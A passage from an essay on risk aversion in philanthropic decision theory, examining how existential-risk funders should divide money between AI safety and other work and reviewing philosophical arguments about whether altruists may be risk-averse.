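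The background risk doesn't have to be especially large either. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, prove that for any gamble with bounded gains and losses and a positive average, accepting it stochastically dominates rejecting it if the background risk is large enough and has a thick lower tail. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, a standard deviation of $200 is enough for two common distributions with exponential tails. They cite a survey of a US bank's clients, with median wealth over $10 million, in which 71% rejected a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, although the daily movements of a large share portfolio would dwarf either result.

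Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets either violate stochastic dominance or judge each risk separately from the others they face, which economists call narrow framing. Difference-making risk aversion makes narrow framing part of the donor's goal, so Tarsney's argument can't change what a fund with that attitude chooses.

Tarsney argues that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect a decision to risk lives on Earth, though this may seem absurd. In Tarsney's example, Methuselah is the only sentient being in the universe and must choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching 100 years or any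 other total. Tarsney thinks a utilitarian who is equally uncertain about the total welfare in the universe is in the same position.

The case for following expected value is weaker when success is very unlikely. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people, and the background has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its average. The action has a positive expected value if the chance of saving the two people exceeds 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance exceeds about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 people instead, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but the action dominates doing nothing only above about 0.3%, a threshold twelve times as high.

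### Whether the conditions hold for extinction

If survival and extinction are the only outcomes that matter, the fund doesn't need Tarsney's result to choose between AI work and other work, because the split with the highest chance of survival already dominates the others.

The result matters more to a risk-averse donor deciding between existential-risk work and a proven health programme. As a rough guide, Tarsney finds that a long shot can't dominate a certain benefit unless its chance of success exceeds the size of that benefit divided by the background's interquartile range, the width of its middle half. He thinks this range is at least a billion lives' worth, because we don't know how many animals have ever lived, whether their lives were good on average, or how much life exists elsewhere.

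Suppose the fund could either save 10,000 lives for certain or raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.06 percentage points. If humanity's future is enormously valuable, an interquartile range of roughly 20 million lives would be enough for the existential-risk work to dominate. Tarsney estimates that the actual range is at least 50 times as wide. Duffy's finding that mild difference-making risk aversion rules out existential-risk projects therefore doesn't apply to a donor who is risk-averse about the world.

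The conditions are harder to meet when the fund compares two ways of improving humanity's future. The world in the earlier example has a 10% chance of extinction (worth 0), a 20% chance of a severe setback (50) and a 70% chance of a good future (100). Suppose one grant moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future, and another moves 2.1 points from the setback to the good future. The grant against setbacks adds more expected value (1.05 versus 1), but REU with *p*² ranks the grant against extinction higher.

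That choice would reverse if the background, meaning the value of everything outside humanity's future, were uncertain enough. If the background has exponential tails, the grant against setbacks dominates once the interquartile range reaches about 730, more than seven times the difference in value between extinction and a good future. If humanity's future could contain 10⁵² lives, a figure Tarsney takes from Bostrom, an interquartile range of a billion lives would be far too narrow.

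The range could still be wide enough if the universe contains many other civilisations with futures as large as ours. Someone who thinks we are probably alone can't rely on that. Tarsney also accepts that the universe may be infinite. If it is, his argument depends on unsettled questions about how to compare infinite amounts of value.

Independence is also doubtful, because humanity's prospects depend on what the grants achieve, and even those of distant civilisations may be correlated with it. If advanced AI is hard to control here, it may be hard to control everywhere, so the rest of the universe could do badly in the same state in which AI work matters most.

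Tarsney also assumes that people can assign a precise probability to everything relevant to the choice. An ambiguity-averse fund that gives the probability of EARLY only as a range from 0.2 to 0.6 rejects this assumption. AI work has the higher expected value only when that probability is above 0.31, so no amount of background uncertainty could make AI work dominate other work across the whole range.

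### Nine funds and a tenth

Other donors' gifts are also part of the background. Suppose that in Buchak's $200 example, everyone else gives at least $200 more to charity A than to charity B. A risk-averse donor should then give the whole $200 to B. Splitting the money would hedge the donor's own gift, but giving it all to B does more to hedge the combined donations.

The same reasoning applies to a larger version of the running example, with ten funds of equal size and linear returns. The field aims to give 5/13 (38%) of its money to AI work, the share at which it adds equally to survival in EARLY and LATE. Nine funds have already given everything to AI work, and the tenth decides last. The table shows how much all ten together add to survival, in hundredths of a percentage point.

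| Tenth fund's AI share | Field's AI share | Added in EARLY | Added in LATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 91.0 | 24.0 |
| 38% | 94% | 94.5 | 22.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100.0 | 20.0 |

The tenth fund should give everything to other work. Even then, AI work gets 90% of the field's money. If the tenth fund copied the field's target, its own grants would add about the same in both states, but the field would be further from its aim.

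A fund this size should divide its money only if the other nine already give between about 32% and 43% of theirs to AI work. If they give less, it should give everything to AI work, and if they give more, it should give everything to other work. For a fund with 1% of the field's money, the range is only one percentage point wide, so small funds would nearly always choose one side even though the target for the whole field is a mixture. The ten funds could reach their target, and most could specialise, if three gave only to AI work, six gave only to other work and one gave 85% to AI work.

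The tenth fund's problem is easy because it decides last. If all ten funds saw that last year's money went to AI work and moved to other work at the same time, the AI share would fall from 100% to zero. If the funds can't communicate, it is safer for each to give AI work the target share of its own money, 38%, because the field's total then matches the target exactly as long as they all do it.

How a fund responds to other funds' spending also depends on its decision rule and its aim. Under minimax regret, a fund that compares each split with the best it could have done itself would still give 69% of its budget to AI work, because the other funds' contributions cancel out of the comparison. It would respond to their spending only if it compared the field's total with the best the whole field could have done.

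The field's 38% target also doesn't account for the background chance of survival, which is 70.90% in EARLY and 90.18% in LATE after the first nine gifts. If the tenth fund mainly wants to raise the lower chance, the one in EARLY, it should join the others in funding AI work, even if that area looks crowded.

With diminishing returns, a fund doesn't need to be risk-averse to fill the gap. If the whole field has the square-root returns described earlier, the AI share that maximizes expected value is 75% when the probability of EARLY is 0.5. The first nine funds have already pushed the AI share above that, so a risk-neutral tenth fund would also give everything to other work. It would do the same whenever that probability is below about 0.7.

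### Where the money is going

Recent figures suggest that some existential-risk funders give most of their money to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants that year. It attributed roughly 86% of about $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity. These percentages cover only one funder, and they are approximate because the author sorted the organisations by looking at their websites and assigned some to two causes.

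Giving to AI safety appears to be growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, an adviser to large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. It estimates about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the rise in a total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. It also reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million.

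Adding these numbers wouldn't give a reliable total. The Longview estimate assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and the Macroscopic figure comes from a job advertisement. For another funder, the bulletin reports only $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. A total could also count some money twice, because an adviser and the donors it advises may both report the same gift. There seems to be no comparable recent total for philanthropic spending on biosecurity or nuclear risk.

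A gap-filling funder who looked only at these philanthropic figures would lean towards biosecurity and nuclear work, because an AI share anywhere near 86% is above both the 38% target and the 69% given by minimax regret. The size of the gap is unclear, but a funder with a small part of the field's money doesn't need to know it precisely.

However, a fund that counts only philanthropic money could give to the wrong kind of work. Governments pay for disease surveillance and arms control, and AI companies pay for safety research. Suppose, using invented figures, that philanthropists spend $500 million on AI work and $50 million on other work, so the AI share is 91%. If governments spend another $1 billion on equally useful other work, the AI share falls to 32%, and a fund aiming for an overall share of 38% should give to AI work instead. A funder who cares about the world has to count all this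 money, though much of what governments spend on public health may do little about the worst pandemics.

A large share also doesn't mean a field has enough money. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post by a grant-maker whose largest funding partner is the foundation Good Ventures, argues that total spending on AI safety is still too low. It adds that new donors can support areas and organisations that Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund. The grant-maker has an interest in attracting donors, but its claim is compatible with the 86% figure, because AI work can receive most of the money and still have the best unfunded projects.

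### Individual and collective giving

Buchak leaves open whether charitable giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. On the individual view, a donor treats everyone else's gifts as part of the background and asks how to use their own money. On the collective view, donors ask how to use their combined money, and the background includes only what would happen if none of them gave.

A dominant funder gets similar answers from both. Suppose it has 80% of the field's money and the target is for AI work to receive 38% of the field's funding. If all other funders give only to AI work, it can reach the target by giving AI work 23% of its own budget. If they give only to other work, it must give AI work 48%. Any fund with at least 62% of the money can reach the target whatever the others do, and a fund that size has to consider the field's balance even if it regards its giving as its own.

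The fund also can't assume that other donors will keep giving to the same causes. If they fill gaps, some will move into AI when the fund moves into biosecurity. The fund may also influence their giving by advising them. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, appointed a managing director to oversee the expansion of its advice to major philanthropists.

For a small donor on the individual view, Buchak's exceptions can conflict. Other donors favour AI work, which is a reason to hedge by funding other work. But the background is vast compared with a small gift, and if it meets Tarsney's conditions, the option with the higher expected value is better even for a risk-averse donor. In the ten-fund case with linear returns, that option is AI work, by 6 to 3.5. Funding other work as a hedge would then make sense only if the two options had nearly equal expected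 value, or if returns diminished enough to favour other work.

The collective view leaves more room for hedging, because Buchak thinks the donors' combined money could be large enough to outweigh the background uncertainty. It also avoids Rio and Renzo's problem. But a collective plan that gives AI work 38% doesn't determine which donor should pay for what, or what one donor should do when the rest ignore it.

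The donors would also need a shared attitude to risk. Buchak suggests they could combine their own attitudes, adopt those of the people they want to help, or look for an objectively correct one. In the ten-fund case, the other nine may have chosen AI work because they maximise expected value and think EARLY has a probability of 0.5. If so, a fair combination of the ten funds' attitudes might be close to risk-neutral, and only the tenth fund would have the 38% target.

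## Whether altruists should be risk-averse

Donors who combine their attitudes to risk, or adopt those of the people they want to help, assume that altruists are permitted to be risk-averse. Philosophers disagree about that, and most of their arguments apply to only some kinds of caution. For example, an objection to risk aversion about the world may not apply to ambiguity aversion, and a good reason to be careful with other people's lives may not justify the caution of a funder who worries about wasting money.

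### The sure-thing principle

Expected utility theory rests on the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some states of the world, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses Allais's original lottery to show how risk aversion can conflict with this. Somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows:

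| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, so only the last 11 should affect the choice between them. The same is true of C and D. On those 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

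Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows these preferences, as it did in the earlier version of Allais's choices. A defender of REU can reply that the first 89 tickets do matter. B guarantees $1 million and A puts it at risk, whereas C and D both leave a large chance of getting nothing. On this view, a person can't judge an option one state at a time, because whether it guarantees anything depends on all the states together.

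Another response, which Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa, keeps the principle but counts feelings such as regret as part of each outcome. This may explain how a gambler chooses, but it is little use to an altruist, because a donor's regret adds almost nothing to the harm of a catastrophe.

The principle counts against REU whether a fund applies REU to the whole world or only to the difference the fund makes. It also counts against the worst-case rule for ambiguity. In the earlier urn with black, red and yellow balls, that rule favours red over black if yellow also wins but black over red if it doesn't, although whether yellow wins should not affect the choice between them.

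The sure-thing principle doesn't rule out every kind of risk aversion. A fund that maximises the average logarithm of the difference it makes obeys the principle, but it changes how it divides its budget when the forecast changes. The fixed 38% share for AI work came from REU, the worst-case rule and maximin, which all violate the principle.

### When the welfare belongs to other people

Snowden argues that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's aims are purely altruistic, even if rationality doesn't require the sure-thing principle. He distinguishes choices about one's own welfare from choices about other people's, and thinks a donor should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others.

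Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes an outbreak that can be used to support this view. A deadly disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response, although it saves 100 fewer lives on average.

Suppose nobody knows which 400 people the safe response would save. Each patient then has a 40% chance of living if the official chooses the safe response and a 50% chance if the official chooses the risky one. A patient who cares only about surviving will prefer the risky response however risk-averse they are, because REU always ranks a higher chance of the better of two outcomes above a lower one. The safe response therefore protects the group against a bad total but lowers every patient's chance of surviving.

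One reply is that losing all 1,000 people would destroy something that 600 separate deaths would not, such as a community or a language. Human extinction would likewise eliminate all future generations. This is a good reason to care more about the last survivors, but it concerns how bad the outcomes are, so an official who maximises expected value can account for this extra loss without being risk-averse.

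The patients' view counts against risk aversion about the world, and more clearly against difference-making risk aversion, since patients gain nothing from an official's record of successes. But it doesn't count against ambiguity aversion. If the risky response's chance of success could be anything from 30% to 70%, a patient who dislikes unknown probabilities could reasonably prefer a known 40%.

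### Many choices taken together

Zhao's own argument doesn't depend on whose welfare is at stake. He tries to convince people who are risk-averse that they should usually act as if they weren't:

1. Each decision belongs to a long series, made up of one person's choices over a lifetime or everybody's choices together.
2. If the risks are independent and no single decision dwarfs the rest, almost everyone would prefer always taking the option with the higher expected value to always taking the safer one.
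3. People should make each choice in the way that fits the series they prefer.

The second premise relies on independent risks evening out when there are many of them, as they do for insurance companies. If officials faced 100 outbreaks like Zhao's, gambling every time would have only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than playing safe every time. A risk-averse official with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would prefer the gambles once there were eight outbreaks. Zhao excludes only extraordinarily risk-averse people, such as someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

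For the third premise, Zhao considers a person who reasons backwards from the last decision of their life. With no more choices to come, they play it safe. Knowing this, they may also play it safe in the decision before, and so on back to the first. They then end up with a series of choices they like less than another they could easily have made. Zhao thinks they should commit to the better series and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice.

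He makes a similar argument about groups. If everyone would prefer a world in which everyone maximises expected value, anyone who plays safe is exempting themselves from a rule they want others to follow.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* replies to Zhao and the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who had argued that REU offers no real alternative to maximising expected value over a lifetime of choices. Wilkinson accepts much of the mathematics but rejects this conclusion. He proves that, in many cases, both REU and expected utility with diminishing value come to agree with expected value if the series of choices is long enough, but it may have to be very long.

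He imagines a donor with $50 who can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. The gamble cures 1% more people on average. A donor who values cures by the square root of their number would prefer to gamble every time only if they faced the choice more than 2,540 times. For a donor who uses a logarithm instead, the threshold is about 5,060 times.

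Wilkinson also claims that 11 repetitions are enough for REU with *p*² to favour the gamble, but Buchak's formula doesn't support this. After 11 repetitions, the gamble scores about 1.1 and the safe option scores 11. The gamble scores higher only after about 320,000 repetitions, or one gift a day for nearly 900 years. This correction strengthens his case. A risk-averse person needs few repetitions to favour an option that is much better on average, as in the outbreak, but very many when the difference is small.

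In some cases the two approaches never agree. A risk-averse person will prefer one cure for certain to an even chance of two or none, which has the same average, however often they face the choice. Under some ways of valuing outcomes, expecting more gambles doesn't make people more willing to take them. Anyone who rejects resolute choice may also become more cautious near the end of life, for instance when writing a will.

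Zhao's argument is against risk aversion about the world, but it works equally well against a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference over a lifetime of independent gifts. Repetition does not remove ambiguity. If between 40% and 60% of the balls in an urn are black, someone betting on a thousand draws still doesn't know beforehand whether black will come up about 400 times or about 600.

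### Why extinction is different

Zhao accepts that his argument fails when the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others. Wilkinson thinks this matters a great deal, because a moral theory most needs to be right when the stakes are highest. His examples of high-stakes decisions include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund the contraceptive pill. If humanity's future is as valuable as many existential-risk funders believe, extinction would outweigh everything else a foundation could affect.

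Extinction risk also doesn't average out over a series. Suppose humanity could adopt a series of new technologies, each of which makes the future 2% more valuable but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Each one raises expected value by about 1%. After 100 of them, the future would be about seven times as valuable if humanity survived, but the chance of survival would be only 37%. Expected value would more than double, so maximising it still favours adopting all 100. REU with *p*² narrowly rejects the first technology and rejects the whole series more firmly. Repetition moves the two rules further apart here because a single extinction cancels every earlier gain and ends the series.

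A fund dividing its money between AI work and other work faces a further problem, because the results of its grants aren't independent. In the running example, a fund that applies REU with *p*² to its own effect gives 38% of its money to AI work when the probability of EARLY is 0.5. If it made the same choice twice, with a separate AI transition each time, it would give everything to AI work, which scores 9 over the two rounds, compared with 8.92 for the 38% split.

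But transformative AI will arrive only once. If the fund spends everything on AI work for two rounds, it adds 20 in EARLY and 4 in LATE, which scores 8. The 38% split still scores higher, and further rounds wouldn't change that. Considering every funder's choices together wouldn't change it either, since they all face the same arrival date.

Zhao's argument therefore doesn't apply to the fund, but this removes only one reason for it to act as if it were risk-neutral. The 38% split still gives humanity a lower chance of survival. And if survival and extinction are the only outcomes that matter, a fund that is risk-averse about the world ranks its options the same way as expected value does.

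### Buchak's default and Pettigrew's moral argument

Snowden sees other people's welfare as a reason to give up risk aversion, but Buchak sees it as a reason to be more cautious. As Mogensen explains her argument, reasonable people have different attitudes to risk, so somebody who chooses for another person shouldn't simply impose their own. They should use the other person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, so that nobody can fairly complain about being exposed to too much risk. Nobody knows the attitudes of future people, so decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. Buchak applies this argument to climate policy.

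Her default favors caution, and she defends this by contrasting risks with ice cream flavors. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even though a sizable minority would rather have vanilla. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizable minority wouldn't, she thinks that isn't a good enough reason to take it on the acquaintance's behalf.

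Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If a funder's risk function is a power of *p*, that weighting corresponds to a power of about 2.6. In the earlier example with a severe setback, preventing extinction would then count about 2.5 times as much as preventing the setback, which is not much more than the 2 times it counts under expected value.

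The limit matters much more if some futures are worse than extinction. A power of 2.6 is well above the 1.5 at which Pettigrew finds that hastening extinction is better than preventing it, but far below the power of about 36 needed for the same result with the less extreme probabilities considered earlier.

Pettigrew's own argument starts from the claim that consequentialism ranks outcomes but doesn't cover how to choose when people are unsure what will happen. For that they need a theory of rational choice, and he thinks the right one is REU. If people use REU with their own attitudes to risk, his conclusion applies only to those who are risk-averse. To extend it to everybody, he argues that people should instead combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected by their choice, with extra weight for the more cautious.

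Pettigrew supports this with a case about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous section before she can ask the others. They all agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to want to go down, while five want to go on. He thinks she should lead them down, even though most would accept the risk.

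He also weakens Buchak's principle. A one-in-a-million chance that somebody would object to a risk shouldn't rule it out, and a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people think them too dangerous. His version applies only when a choice could cause harm, so someone planning a holiday for two can choose a city that might be either good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good, even if their companion is risk-averse.

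Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more familiar duty, not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent, better explains the hikers' case. This duty also accounts for cases that Pettigrew's view has difficulty explaining. A doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without finding out how risk-averse the patient is. And a person may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, because losing a raffle does no harm.

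If they are right, the hikers' case gives an existential-risk fund little guidance, because the fund isn't leading anyone into danger. People already face AI and pandemic risks they never agreed to, and every split of the budget reduces some of those risks.

Buchak's default and Pettigrew's argument both support aversion to bad outcomes for the people a decision affects, which here means risk aversion about how the world turns out. Neither justifies a funder's aversion to making no difference, because the people affected have no stake in whether this funder's money saved them. A similar default might be possible for unknown probabilities, but it would need a separate argument.

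### Whose attitude, and to what

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question why donors should use other people's risk attitudes. Buchak treats such an attitude as a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals, not as a fact about what is good for them. If that is correct, someone who wants to promote that person's welfare has little reason to adopt the attitude, unless they are acting as an elected representative or a legal proxy, and a private foundation is neither. Mogensen makes a similar point, citing Thoma's later work on taking risks for others, that if all that matters morally is achieving good outcomes, it isn't clear why anyone should defer to attitudes that have nothing to do with how good those outcomes are.

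But Mogensen offers another reason to defer. Acting for somebody's sake while ignoring how they would choose is disrespectful in much the same way as paternalism. It may even be harder to excuse than paternalism, since the person acting doesn't claim to know better.

He then argues that this kind of respect doesn't lead to Pettigrew's rule. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the common preferences in Allais's lottery, preferring B to A and C to D. An official can give Afryea A and Beom-seok D, or give Afryea B and Beom-seok C. Both prefer the second arrangement. But whichever ticket comes up, the two arrangements pay the same two amounts, though who gets which may differ. On ticket 100, for example, one person gets $1 million and the other gets nothing under either arrangement.

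An official who cares only about how good the results are should therefore be indifferent, but one who wants to respect the two people's attitudes should choose the arrangement they both prefer. Pettigrew's rule combines the attitudes and applies the result to total welfare, so it permits either choice. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a similar case to argue that risk attitudes don't reflect people's interests, since otherwise an impartial official would have to call one of two equally good policies better.

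Pettigrew replies that other plausible theories can also override a unanimous preference. For example, an official who maximises total expected welfare may do so when people disagree about the probabilities. Mogensen answers that anyone who bases a principle on respect for people can't ignore what all of them want, though he doesn't claim that unanimous preferences should always win.

Pettigrew later argued that officials need to justify only their choice of risk function to the people affected, since morality settles which outcomes are good. Mogensen replies that a strict consequentialist has no reason to favour one reasonable risk function over another because of what other people think. Anyone who does so is relying on a duty of respect, and Afryea and Beom-seok could complain that the official had failed in that duty. This is a strong reply to Pettigrew's second argument, but it doesn't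 affect his first, because someone who is already risk-averse can apply REU to the value of the world without deferring to anyone.

### People who may never exist

The appeal to other people's attitudes to risk is harder to defend for future people, because today's choices affect who will be born. Nearly everyone who could live after this century will exist only if humanity survives. Mogensen objects that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they don't exist, so we can't calculate how good a gamble is for them.

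Some philosophers would assign non-existence a value of zero. Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the claim that logic has a temperature. A funder could instead consider only people who will exist whatever happens, but this would exclude almost everyone in the long-run future.

He also tests a more complicated rule. It first evaluates an option for each possible population, using everyone's attitude to risk assuming that population exists, and then applies REU across the populations. In the table's example, each column has a one-in-three chance, and a dash means that the person never exists.

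| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, first option | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, second option | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second option differs from the first only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the rule scores the first option 6.67 and the second 4.56. The second scores lower because adding Csaba makes the populations in states 2 and 3 the same, so the rule treats those two states as a single gamble for each person and lowers its value for risk. Yet the second option leaves no one worse off, and it is hard to see who could object to it.

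Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a different difficulty, which is that a decision can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. They imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, her choice turns out to be wrong by that child's attitude, because the cautious child's attitude favours having waited and the risk-loving child's favours not having waited.

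She could avoid this by judging each option using the attitude to risk that the child would have under it. But suppose she must choose between raising the child in a quiet suburb, where the child would become cautious, and in a city, where the child would become bold. The chances are the same in both places, but each possible outcome is slightly better in the suburb. A bold child would value these uncertain prospects more than a cautious one would, so this method favours the city despite its worse outcomes.

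This problem affects Pettigrew's rule more than Buchak's default, because a funder who assumes that everyone is equally and very cautious doesn't need to predict who will be born. As a partial answer, Pettigrew thinks the funder should reject a risk if every population that might exist would reject it, even without knowing which one will exist. But that settles only the cases where all those populations would agree. Mogensen's objection also applies to Buchak's default, because assuming that a possible person is cautious doesn't give them any welfare in a world where they never exist.

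People who are already alive and want only to survive will prefer whatever gives them the best chance, like the patients in Zhao's outbreak. Respect for their attitudes is therefore no reason to favor the 38% split.

### What donors' choices reveal

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, tested how people react to uncertainty when they give. They recruited a representative sample of 1,506 people in the UK and analysed 1,245 after removing those who failed comprehension or attention checks. Participants could give money they had earned in the study to one of two real charities. One had a high, measurable chance of success, like a soup kitchen, and the other had a small chance that was hard to measure, like work to prevent nuclear war.

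The researchers expected people who disliked risk or ambiguity to favour the surer charity. They found little or no evidence of this, and further tests suggested that any effect was absent or negligible. When participants saw only one charity instead of a pair, those with purely altruistic motives gave more to an uncertain charity than those who gave for the warm feeling of giving did.

This makes it harder to accept Buchak's explanation that people prefer proven charities because they generally dislike unknown probabilities. People may instead choose causes they know or can picture easily. But the participants were giving away small sums, and a foundation's board might think differently about $100 million.

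Earlier experiments had mixed results. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes cite one in which people gave less when a donation was risky and they could keep the money themselves, and another in which uncertainty about whether the recipient needed help didn't make people less generous.

People's choices about lives can also depend on wording. Zhao cites an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which most people preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When the same options were described by how many people would die, most chose the gamble. Preferences that reverse with the wording are poor evidence of how people ought to choose. This doesn't affect Zhao's argument, because he uses these reactions only to show that many people don't start out as maximisers of expected value.

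Some preferences also change when people think again. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, then pointed out where their answers conflicted with the assumptions of expected utility theory. On average, the students' revised answers fitted almost all of those assumptions better, which suggests that some of the original departures were mistakes. But the students didn't necessarily become risk-neutral, because expected utility theory allows people to value each extra dollar less than the one before. They were also planning for their own retirement, and Snowden doesn't object to caution in that kind of choice.

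How much people's actual attitudes to risk matter depends on the argument. Snowden and Zhao are trying to change how donors choose, so a survey showing that most donors are risk-averse wouldn't refute them. Pettigrew's first argument depends on a donor's own attitude, though he requires it to be rational and reasonable. His second depends on the attitudes of everyone a decision affects. He cites research suggesting that most people are risk-averse and expects this to remain true, but nobody can survey the people who would live in the futures he describes.
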